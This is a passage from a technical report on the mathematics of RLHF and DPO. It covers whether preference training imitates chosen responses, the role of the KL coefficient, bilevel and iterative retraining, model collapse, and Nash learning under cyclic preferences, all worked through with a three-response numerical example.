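The claim is also exactly true for data in which the winning response is drawn from π_chosen and the losing response is drawn independently from π_ref. The responses are labelled by their source, without anyone comparing them.

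Now take two responses a and b from such a dataset. The odds that a is the one from π_chosen are

[π_chosen(a)·π_ref(b)] / [π_chosen(b)·π_ref(a)]

These odds equal the ratio π_chosen/π_ref at a, divided by the same ratio at b. The pairwise loss fits the logarithm of the odds as r(a) − r(b), so minimizing it gives r = log(π_chosen/π_ref) plus a constant, which is the exact cloning reward.

The result is well known from contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real examples from random ones. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) train a scoring function to pick out one true sample from a set of random ones. They show that the best score is proportional to a ratio of densities, however many random samples there are. Ma and Collins prove that this kind of training converges to the right conditional distribution even with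 a single random sample per example, if the model can represent that distribution.

A loss with a biased estimate of log Z can still have the right minimum because two errors cancel in the gradient there. One is the error from the logarithm. The other arises because one member of the pair now comes from π_chosen, which favours high rewards, rather than from the reference policy, so the pair overestimates Z. In the example, at the exact cloning rewards, the average estimate is 1.06 and the true value is 1.

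The constant in the result is also harmless here. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) stresses that this type of loss finds the density ratio only up to a constant factor, so the learned ratio can't be used directly to estimate mutual information. An energy-based policy divides by Z, which cancels the factor.

### DPO as imitation

Xiao and colleagues apply the contrastive result to DPO. They assume that the chosen response comes from π_chosen and the rejected one from π_ref, so minimizing the pairwise loss gives log(π_chosen/π_ref). They then write the reward as β·log(π_θ/π_ref), as DPO does, which turns the pairwise loss into the DPO loss. Under this assumption and with β = 1, the best policy is π_chosen.

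The algebra is correct, but preference data do not usually fit the assumption. The reference policy usually generates the rejected response, as assumed, but responses are rejected because they lose a comparison, so they are not a representative sample of the policy's output. Their distribution is 2·π_ref(y)·(1 − w(y)), which in the example gives probabilities of 0.189 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.478 for C.

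The label also makes the two responses statistically dependent. The loser is C 42% of the time when A wins, but 59% of the time when C wins, because C seldom beats anything except another copy of itself.

One can separate these two effects by shuffling. For a single prompt with many comparisons, match each winner with a loser from some other comparison. Winners and losers are then independent, although the losers still have the wrong distribution. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss on independent winners and losers recovers the logarithm of the winners' density divided by the losers' density. Applying this to the example gives an intermediate policy:

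| Data for the pairwise loss | Rewards of A, B and C | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Winners with independent draws from π_ref | 0.36, 0, −0.57 | 0.478, 0.333, 0.189 |
| Winners with shuffled losers | 0.93, 0, −0.93 | 0.644, 0.255, 0.101 |
| Winners with the responses they beat | 1.10, 0, −1.10 | 0.692, 0.231, 0.077 |

The winners are the same in all three rows, so the choice of rejected responses alone changes A from 0.478 to 0.692. Rejected responses would not affect a method that only imitated the winners. Self-play fine-tuning, which pairs answers from a dataset with the model's own answers, is much closer to the first row.

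DIL, Xiao and colleagues' own algorithm, makes a similar substitution. It needs samples from the reference policy to estimate π_chosen/π_ref, and it uses the rejected responses as those samples. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they could use both the chosen and the rejected responses. They prefer the rejected ones because they want to make those responses less likely, and they report that this works well in practice. Under the sampling scheme above, though, only the two sets together follow π_ref. With the rejected responses alone, DIL's default least-squares loss estimates the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one when nothing else constrains the estimate.

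RLHF at β = 1 exactly imitates a different expert, but only in the uninformative sense. Pukdee and colleagues show that any Bradley–Terry choice probabilities can also arise from winners and losers drawn independently. If the losers come from π_ref, the winners must come from π_ref·exp(r*)/Z. The expert that RLHF imitates is therefore the tilted policy, which is the optimum of RLHF itself, and none of the recorded responses came from it.

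### Two equally likely responses

Imitating the chosen responses from ordinary labelled pairs matches RLHF exactly in one small case. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference policy produces them equally often, and developers keep only the pairs whose two responses differ. Every pair then contains both A and B, so the mean of exp(reward) over the pair equals Z. If labellers prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, A makes up 75% of the chosen responses, and RLHF at β = 1 also gives A a probability of 75%.

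Both conditions matter. If the pairs of identical responses stay in, A's share of the chosen responses falls to 62.5%, while RLHF still gives A 75%. If developers discard those pairs but the reference policy writes A only 20% of the time, A still makes up 75% of the chosen responses. RLHF gives A only 43%, because it starts from a reference policy that writes A less often. Imitation therefore raises A's share more than RLHF does, and more than doubles it. The doubling bound doesn't apply here because the identical pairs were discarded.

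Xiao and colleagues replace π_ref with a half-and-half weighting, which treats every comparison as if it were this case. The weighting is exact for a single comparison, and training on the loss then clones the annotator's choice between two given responses. Imitating that choice is different from imitating the distribution of winning responses, because the choice determines how much better one response is than another but not how often a model should write either.

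## Does the answer depend on the strength of the KL penalty?

Yes. Proposition 4.1 covers only β = 1, and developers often use a much smaller β. As β falls below 1, the optimal policy puts more of its probability on the highest-reward response and moves further from the distribution of chosen responses. As before, calculations and arguments without a citation are original to this report.

### The optimal policy at other values of β

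Write π_1 for the tilted policy at β = 1. It is proportional to π_ref·exp(r), so exp(r) is proportional to π_1/π_ref. Substituting this into the formula for the tilted policy gives

π_β ∝ π_ref · (π_1/π_ref)^(1/β) = π_ref^(1−1/β) · π_1^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive a more general version, in which the reference and the optimal policy for any one β determine the optimal policies for all the others.

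On a logarithmic scale, the formula is a weighted sum, with weight 1 − 1/β on the reference and 1/β on π_1. Above β = 1, both weights are positive, so the policy lies between the reference and π_1, and at β = 2 it is halfway. Below β = 1, the weight on the reference is negative, so the policy lies beyond π_1. At β = 0.5, for example, the weights are −1 and 2, and the policy is twice as far from the reference as π_1 is.

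For the three-response example the policies are:

| β | A | B | C | Ratio A:B, equal to B:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.371 | 0.332 | 0.297 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.302 | 0.174 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.077 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.099 | 0.011 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | below 10⁻⁹ | 59,049 |

As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the reference. As β approaches 0, the probability of A approaches 1, because A has the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, their probabilities in this limit stay in the same proportions as under the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows this for rewards of 0 and 1.

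When the reference is uneven, β also determines how much more reward a rare response needs to become more likely than a common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two responses become equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Suppose again that the reference writes C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. The reward gap between A and C is 2.20, so they become equally likely at β = 2.20/ln 18, or about 0.76. At β = 1, the trained model still writes C, the worst response, twice as often as A.

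Liu and colleagues used the formula to simulate a change in β without retraining, by combining the next-token scores of the reference and trained models. When they asked how to make a fake credit card, the trained model advised against it. With an effective β one tenth of the training value, the warnings became more emphatic but the text began to lose coherence. The method may cause part of this loss, since applying the formula token by token only approximates applying it to whole responses. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same idea to diffusion models, reports that the best results came from blends between the two models, not from going beyond the trained one.

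### Looking for a β that matches the chosen responses

In the example, no value of β makes the tilted policy match the distribution of chosen responses, which is 0.478 for A, 0.333 for B and 0.189 for C. Because the rewards are equally spaced and the reference policy is uniform, the tilted policy's ratio of A to B always equals its ratio of B to C. Among the chosen responses, these ratios are 1.43 and 1.76.

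One value comes very close, though. At β ≈ 2.45 the tilted policy is 0.488, 0.312 and 0.199, and the forward KL from the chosen responses is only 0.001, compared with 0.115 at β = 1. There is a general reason for this. When reward differences are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. Exact imitation multiplies the reference probability of y by 2w(y), where w(y) is its chance of beating a random reference response. With r̄ for the average reward under the reference, this factor is

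2w(y) ≈ 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/2 ≈ exp((r(y) − r̄)/2)

which, apart from a constant, is the tilt for β = 2. So if annotators can barely tell the responses apart, RLHF at β = 2 almost imitates the ones they chose.

For larger reward differences, the best β also depends on the prompt, so a single β can't be best for every prompt in a dataset. In the version of the example where C makes up 90% of the reference's output, the closest match is at β ≈ 3.4. In both versions, however, RLHF resembles imitation most closely under a stronger penalty than Proposition 4.1 assumes.

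### What β = 1 means

The tilted policy depends only on r/β, so doubling both the reward and the coefficient leaves the policy unchanged. This means β alone doesn't determine how strong the penalty is; the scale of the reward matters too. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the penalty coefficient by the scale of the reward and working with the quotient.

In the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement among annotators sets the units of reward, because the reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose one over the other. Suppose a more consistent group ranks the example's responses in the same order, but chooses A over B, and B over C, 90% of the time instead of 75%. Each of these gaps doubles from ln 3 to ln 9, and RLHF at β = 1 now gives A a probability of 0.89, the same as the first group's rewards give at β = 0.5.

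At β = 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by the annotators' odds. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and three quarters of annotators prefer A, the trained model writes A three times as often as B. At β = 0.1, it writes A 59,049 times as often as B, although a quarter of annotators still prefer B.

These units measure how reliably people tell two responses apart, which can be quite different from how much better one response is. For example, nearly all annotators may notice a spelling mistake in an otherwise identical answer but split almost evenly over a serious factual error because few of them spot it.

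Repeated training also changes the effective coefficient. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows that m rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/m if every round uses the same reward and each later round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 give the policy in the row for β = 0.5.

### The coefficients that developers use

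GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for generating images from text and 0.02 for editing images, where it considers outputs more likely to collapse onto a narrow range. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares mathematical reasoning runs at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning drops the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, instead of fixing its value.

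Most of these figures come from image generation and training with automatic verifiers, so they are only a rough guide to RLHF on human comparisons of text. They also use different rewards, so they aren't directly comparable. But with a reward in Bradley–Terry units, the smaller values would make the penalty very weak. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, if both are equally likely under the reference model. In Bradley–Terry units, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of annotators prefer the better response.

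The coefficient in a published recipe may also differ from the one that training effectively applies. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses, most simply by averaging the log-ratio of policy to reference. Shah and colleagues show that subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the right gradient on average, provided the samples come from the current policy. Some implementations instead add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it directly. Its gradient then averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β. Runs of this kind with the model Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, puts a different estimate in the loss. Training with it was stable in these experiments, but its gradient is biased, so it doesn't optimise the stated objective.

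### Rescaling the reward to make β equal 1

Dividing the reward by β and setting the KL coefficient to 1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Defenders of the imitation claim can therefore reply that requiring β = 1 is no real restriction, since every RLHF run is a run at β = 1 with some reward. This is correct for the second stage. But Proposition 4.1 also requires the reward to be the one learned in the first stage, and only one scale of the reward fits the comparison data. If the original β was not 1, the rescaled reward doesn't meet that requirement.

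The example shows the cost. For comparisons of A with B, the true rewards predict that A wins 75% of the time:

| Reward used | Predicted chance that A beats B | Average Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards (a coin toss) | 50% | 0.69 |
| r | 75% | 0.56 |
| r divided by 0.5 | 90% | 0.65 |
| r divided by 0.1 | 99.998% | 2.75 |

The reward that makes β = 0.1 equivalent to β = 1 has four times the loss of a coin toss when predicting the annotators' choices, so fitting a reward to those choices in the ordinary way could not produce it.

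One could instead build β into the first stage, as DPO does, and train on −log σ(β·(r̃_w − r̃_l)). This yields the rescaled reward r̃ = r/β directly. But in the cloning argument, this loss trains the energy-based policy π_ref·exp(β·r̃)/Z, which is π_1, while the second stage still produces π_β, the policy that developers deploy. The two policies are the same only when β = 1.

Xiao and colleagues take neither route, since β enters their argument only at the distillation step. Even if their cloning step were exact, the resulting policy would be proportional to π_ref^(1−1/β)·π_chosen^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that policy produces A 97% of the time, although A makes up only 48% of the chosen responses. Behaviour cloning aims to reproduce how often the expert gives each answer, and this policy does not. One may still call it imitation, but only in the loose sense in which a pupil who always gives the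 teacher's favourite answer imitates the teacher.

### KL-regularised reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

In 2022, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpreted KL-regularised reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, a broader view that does not depend on β = 1. Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the posterior.

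In the three-response example, the likelihoods at β = 1 have the ratio 9:3:1. Halving β to 0.5 squares them, which has the same effect as observing the same evidence twice. β therefore sets how much weight the reward gets relative to the prior. Training is then variational inference, which searches for the closest available approximation to a posterior that is too complex to compute exactly.

On this view the penalty is part of the goal. A language model should keep its range of plausible responses and revise their probabilities based on the reward, whereas pure reward maximisation would leave it with only the best one. Critics can answer that a model that has to act should give the best response, and that developers who value variety should reward it. For them the penalty is a practical way to keep the policy close to text on which the reward is reliable. The mathematics doesn't settle this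 disagreement, because both sides agree on which policy is optimal under the penalised objective.

The reverse-KL identity guarantees a target for every β above 0, but not for β = 0. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, any split of the probability among tied best responses earns the same expected reward. Using the limiting policy as β approaches 0 as the target doesn't fix this. A language model normally gives every text at least a tiny probability, including wrong answers that have zero probability under the limiting policy, so its reverse KL from that policy is infinite.

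*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the Bayesian view to other kinds of training. It describes supervised fine-tuning, learning from examples in a prompt, and KL-regularised reinforcement learning as versions of one procedure. Each combines a reference model with a signal to form a posterior, then fits a model to that posterior by minimising forward KL. For RLHF, this means sampling responses from the reference model, weighting each by exp(r/β), and fine-tuning on the weighted sample. In the example at β = 1, the weights are 9, 3 and 1, and fine-tuning ends at π_1.

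This brings RLHF close to behaviour cloning in which the reference policy provides the demonstrations and each is weighted according to its reward. Fan limits the equivalence to the target and does not claim that practical algorithms reach it. Weighted cloning is also inefficient when β is small. At β = 0.1, one sample of A outweighs 59,000 samples of B, so most of the data has almost no effect.

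### Whether every reward maximiser is an imitator

The Bayesian argument does not require the reward to come from people. Suppose developers reward a model for the share of its letters that are "e", with the usual KL penalty. The optimum is a tilted policy, and training minimises reverse KL to it. If matching a target defined by the reward counts as imitation, this model is also an imitator, although nobody has provided demonstrations of such writing. The same would be true for any reward with a KL penalty, so calling RLHF imitation would not distinguish it from other training of this kind.

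GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page that "It's all just distribution matching." "Distribution matching" describes the identity better than "imitation" does, because matching a distribution doesn't require an expert. It also distinguishes the standard RLHF objective from some other forms of reinforcement learning. An objective without a penalty has no target to match. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that replacing the usual penalty with a forward one, KL(π_ref‖π), gives an objective whose gradient is not that of a forward KL to any fixed target.

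In some cases the target exists independently of the reward maximiser. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilted policy at β = 1 is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Developers could sample from it by generating texts with the reference policy and keeping each one with the probability that it is inoffensive. Cloning the texts they kept would be imitation in the ordinary sense, and it would have the same optimum as reinforcement learning. Similarly, if the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the tilted policy approaches the distribution of the reference policy's correct answers as β approaches 0.

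Human comparisons do not normally provide such a dataset, because the recorded winners follow π_chosen instead.

### When annotators almost always agree

These results all assume finite rewards. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) examines what happens when that assumption fails. If annotators always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can match their choices only with an infinite reward gap. The gap stays infinite when divided by the penalty strength β, so the optimal policy never produces B, however strong the penalty.

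A small dataset can look unanimous even when annotators disagree. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, three independent comparisons will all favour A 42% of the time. Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on three responses, with one comparison for each pair. One response won both of its comparisons, and the policy converged to always giving that response at every KL coefficient they tried.

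They argue that two-stage RLHF is less vulnerable because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit and keeps its rewards finite. Suppose the fitted reward gap stops at 10 and the reference writes both responses equally often. The optimal policy favours A by odds of 2.7 to 1 at β = 10 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 1. The penalty again limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but the size of the gap now reflects how developers trained the reward model rather than how much the annotators disagreed, so β = 1 no longer has its earlier meaning.

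If annotators unanimously rank A above B and B above C, imitating the chosen responses gives A a probability equal to its share of the wins, which is only 5/9 in the example, or 2/3 without the identical pairs. RLHF with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward instead gives A all the probability at any β.

To keep the penalty effective, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response wins a comparison. When the competing response is drawn from the reference policy, this probability is w(y). It never exceeds 1, so the penalty can always limit its effect. For example, if the reference policy chooses equally between two responses and annotators unanimously prefer one, the trained policy chooses that one 62% of the time at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

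IPO can also come much closer to imitation than RLHF does. Its optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(w/β). When β = 0.5 and w is near one half, this factor is close to proportional to the imitation factor 2w. In the three-response example with unanimous annotators, IPO at β = 0.5 gives the responses probabilities of 0.563, 0.289 and 0.148, while imitating the chosen responses gives 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111 if identical pairs are kept.

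## Is the problem truly bilevel, and what is its equilibrium?

Proposition 4.1 has two levels, but it isn't bilevel in the usual sense, because the policy in it has no effect on the reward fit. The policy affects the fit only when developers collect comparisons from the policy they are training. If they keep doing this and clone the winners each time, the model drifts towards a single best response instead of settling at the equilibrium the proposition describes. Calculations and arguments without a citation are again this report's own.

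### Two problems in sequence

In a bilevel problem, the quality of an outer choice u depends on the solution of an inner problem, which itself depends on u:

minimise over u: F(u, v*(u)), where v*(u) is the v that minimises G(u, v)

Suppose a city sets a toll u to reduce congestion, and drivers then choose the routes v*(u) that suit them best. The city can't choose the routes, so it has to anticipate how drivers will respond to each toll. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds.

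In Proposition 4.1, the outer problem is to choose the trained policy π_θ, and the inner problem is to fit the reward model by minimising KL(π_chosen‖π_φ). The inner problem does not contain θ, so its solution is the same for every policy. Developers can therefore fit the reward once, freeze it and train any number of policies on it. Most bilevel work on RLHF reverses the levels, with the reward outside and the policy inside. The order makes no difference while the comparisons are fixed, because the reward loss does not depend on the policy.

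The levels are linked if people compare responses from the policy being trained. Changing the reward then changes the policy, which changes the responses people compare and therefore the loss used to judge the reward. Many online RLHF methods have this loop, but they usually treat each new batch of comparisons as fixed when they refit the reward. A truly bilevel method would also account for the reward's effect on the next batch.

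### PARL and SAIL

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, formulate RLHF as a bilevel problem. The outer problem is to find the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, where the compared behaviour comes from the policy that is optimal for that reward. The inner problem is to find this policy. They argue that ordinary online RLHF optimises an incorrect objective because it ignores how the compared behaviour depends on the reward.

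The gradient of Chakraborty and colleagues' outer objective has two parts. One improves the reward's predictions on the current comparisons, as in ordinary reward fitting. The other accounts for how the comparisons change, and it requires the derivative of the optimal policy with respect to the reward. Computing that derivative exactly involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row for every policy parameter, and a language model has billions of parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples, but they tested it on simulated robot control rather than on a language model.

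Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the matrix by using the substitution behind DPO. If the inner problem includes the usual KL penalty, its solution is the tilted policy, so one can write the reward as β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that cancels, as in DPO. Substituting this into the outer problem leaves a single level:

maximise over π: E[log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

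This is the DPO objective, except that the average is over pairs sampled from π. The reduction is exact if the policy can represent every tilted policy. The objective's gradient again has two parts. One is DPO's gradient on the current pairs, and the other shifts the policy towards pairs on which its predictions are already good. Neither part requires second derivatives.

The second part has an awkward consequence in the three-response example. Take β = 1 and a uniform reference, and let annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. At the tilted policy, the implied reward predicts the annotators perfectly, so the DPO part of the gradient is zero. The other part is not, because some pairs are easier to predict than others. Annotators choose A over C 90% of the time, while the label on two copies of A is a coin toss. The policy can therefore lower its average loss by writing C more often:

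| Policy (A, B, C) | Predicted chance that A beats C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.692, 0.231, 0.077 (tilted policy) | 90% | 0.608 |
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 75% | 0.582 |

The policy in the lower row predicts the annotators less well and produces the worst response more than three times as often, yet it scores better. It never produces B, so no comparison tests the mistaken reward it implies for B. Discarding pairs of identical responses doesn't solve the problem, since the best policy then produces A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, and still never produces B.

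This weakens the argument that ignoring the link is an error. With unlimited data and Bradley–Terry annotators, a method that ignores the link recovers the true reward, while the exact bilevel objective does not. However, Ding and colleagues report clear gains over earlier iterative methods, so the mismatch at the exact optimum does not necessarily hurt in practice, where data are limited and training stops early.

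### Bilevel work in 2026

Later work has focused on whether training on such objectives converges. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the SAIL objective has a single, well-behaved peak close to the starting policy. The guarantee covers only a small region, since for the paper's simplified class of policies, β times the distance in parameters must stay below about 0.174. The three-response example indeed has two local optima: the policy without B, and a slightly worse one that gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16.

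To fix this, they add the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), which they call reverse KL but is forward KL in the terms used here. A large enough penalty produces a single optimum over the whole range of parameters they allow. But that optimum is for the modified objective, so the result doesn't show that training finds the best policy for SAIL's original objective.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, show how much harder the link makes the problem. They train on rankings of several responses that may contain errors. When the lists of responses are fixed in advance, their objective is convex and training approaches the global optimum. When the current policy generates the lists, the objective is no longer convex, and they can guarantee only that training approaches a point where it is nearly flat. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language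 Models* (2026) keeps SAIL's pairwise form but optimises for the worst case over a set of possible annotators.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, study the general leader–follower problem, in which a controller sets the reward and anticipates the policy that will result. Their algorithm updates both levels together without second derivatives, and they tested it on a grid world and on training a small language model to write happy tweets. They can also solve the inner problem without an entropy bonus on the policy, but their proven bound on the number of samples needed for an error of ε then grows as ε⁻¹⁰, compared with ε⁻³ with a fixed bonus.

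None of these papers makes Proposition 4.1 bilevel. They study a loop that its fixed distribution of chosen responses leaves out.

### Retraining a model on its own chosen responses

Xiao and colleagues call π_chosen = π_φ = π_θ the equilibrium of their problem. If the compared responses came from the reference policy, this is only a solution at which both divergences are zero. An equilibrium in the usual sense would also have to persist when developers collect new comparisons from π_θ and repeat the procedure.

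Suppose they do repeat it, with exact cloning in each round. The one-round formula for the chosen responses now applies to the current model π:

π_next(y) = 2·π(y)·w_π(y)

where w_π(y) is the probability that y beats a random response from π itself. The model is at rest if π_next = π, so every response that it still gives must win exactly half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, responses with higher rewards win more often, so all the remaining responses must have the same reward.

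The three-response example has no ties, so the probabilities can stop changing only when one response has all the probability. The first round raises A's probability to 0.478, as before. A wins 65.9% of the time against this stronger mixture, so the second round raises its probability to 2 × 0.478 × 0.659 = 0.630.

| Rounds of retraining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
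| 1 | 0.478 | 0.333 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.285 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.208 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.922 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

Once A dominates, B wins about a quarter of its comparisons, so B's share roughly halves in each round. The optimal RLHF policy at β = 1 is not a fixed point either, because one round of cloning the winners among its own samples would raise A's share from 0.692 to 0.815.

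### Convergence to the highest reward

Ferbach and colleagues prove that this drift is general. Their motivating example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the JourneyDB dataset contains these enlarged images, which other developers may use to train new models.

They use the choice rule described earlier, in which a user picks one of K samples, and assume that each new model exactly matches the distribution of the picks. The reward stays the same throughout and has an upper limit r_max, and the initial model must give some probability to samples with rewards arbitrarily close to that limit. In each round, the average of exp(reward) then rises by at least

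[(K − 1)/K] · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max)

where Var is the variance under the current model. In the first round of the example this guarantees a rise of 0.64, and the actual rise is 1.16. Since the average can't exceed exp(r_max), the variance must shrink towards zero.

A stronger theorem holds if the initial model gives positive probability to samples whose reward is exactly r_max. The model then converges to its initial distribution restricted to those samples, which is also the limit of the tilted policy as β approaches 0. Ferbach and colleagues note that when users choose from unlimited lists, retraining matches RLHF at every step, because t rounds of retraining give the RLHF optimum at β = 1/t.

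They illustrated the theorem with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and used simulated choices to select 2,500 to keep. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, without intending to favour any of them. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

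*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) relaxes the assumption of a single fixed taste by allowing noisy raters who differ from one another. Retraining still converges, but a small change in reward can alter the final model completely. For instance, if outputs A and B have nearly equal rewards, a slight increase in B's reward can change the final model from one that always produces A to one that always produces B.

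In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. The model can then collapse permanently onto any response that has features no other response shares, if both the model and its users start close enough to that response. The collapse therefore no longer has to end at the response users originally liked best, and could even end at C.

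Mixing in data from a fixed reference at every round prevents the collapse. Zhao and colleagues show that retraining converges to a unique fixed point from any start if more than (K − 1)/K of the training data comes from the reference. For pairs (K = 2), this means more than half. In the three-response example with 60% reference data, the model settles at probabilities of about 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25, which are closer to the reference than those produced by a single round of pure cloning.

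Reference data are not a complete defence. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when malicious users selected some of the samples. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes mixing in real data as only a partial remedy for lost diversity and instead proposes selecting samples according to several preferences.

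### RLHF with a fixed reference

RLHF can also collect new comparisons from the latest policy without drifting in this way. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward does not depend on how often each pair occurs. Changing the policy that generates the pairs therefore does not change the reward, provided the comparisons still connect all the responses. With the same reward, reference and β, the second stage produces the same π_β.

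The tilted policy is therefore an equilibrium of this loop. In the example at β = 1, developers could compare responses from the trained policy, refit the reward and retrain any number of times, and A would stay at 0.692. The collapse returns if each round uses the latest policy as its reference, because repeated tilting has the same effect as lowering β.

With limited data, the source of the pairs still affects how accurately developers learn each reward. The tilted policy produces the pair A and C in 10.7% of comparisons but B and C in only 3.6%, so it provides little direct evidence about the difference in reward between B and C. Developers therefore have reason to collect comparisons from the current policy if they mainly care about its common responses, and to keep older comparisons if they also care about rarer ones.

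### When preferences form a cycle

The equilibrium at π_β depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there are three responses, P, Q and R, and three groups of annotators. The first group, 30% of the total, always prefers P to Q. The second, 35%, always prefers Q to R, and the third, also 35%, always prefers R to P. Annotators toss a coin for any other pair. Overall, P beats Q 65% of the time, Q beats R 67.5% of the time, and R beats P 67.5% of the time. No reward can reproduce these results, because it would have to rank P above Q, Q above R, and R above P.

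The example is a special case of one that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that the fitted reward now depends on the policy that generated the pairs, because a response gets a high reward for being preferred to the responses it happened to be compared with.

This can prevent the loop from settling. For example, if the comparisons come from a policy that writes Q 80% of the time and P and R 10% each, P gets the highest reward because it does best against Q. RLHF with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference then produces P 98% of the time. If developers replace the old comparisons with new ones from this policy, R gets the highest reward. Repeating the process gives the highest reward to Q, and then to P again. The penalty for departing from the fixed reference is too weak to stop the cycle.

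Munos and colleagues replace the reward with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Such a model can represent cycles, and the right answer for a given pair doesn't depend on how often the pair occurs. They then look for the policy

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. This guarantees that π* has at least an even chance of being preferred over any other policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a "von Neumann winner".

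In the cyclic example, the Nash equilibrium assigns 35% probability to P, 35% to Q and 30% to R. With evenly sampled pairs and no KL penalty, RLHF would always give Q, although 65% of annotators prefer P to Q. Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with a divided population. It also changes smoothly as the groups change in size, whereas RLHF's output can jump from one response to another. The case for Nash learning is weaker if real preferences rarely form cycles, which has long been disputed. A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member ranks the responses consistently.

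In practice the game includes a KL penalty for each player. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium, known as a quantal response equilibrium. Since each player's best reply is a tilted policy with win probability as its reward, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w_π(y)/β)

IPO uses the same formula with the reference as a fixed opponent. In the three-response example, A's equilibrium probability is 0.49 at β = 0.5 and 0.91 at β = 0.1.

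Without the penalty, retraining on chosen responses leaves a Nash policy unchanged. Every response that the policy gives wins exactly half the time against the policy itself, so the chosen responses have the same distribution as its output. The equality π_chosen = π_θ then holds even when π_θ generates the pairs. However, a policy that retraining leaves unchanged need not be a Nash equilibrium. A model that always outputs C is also unchanged, although A would beat it 90% of the time.

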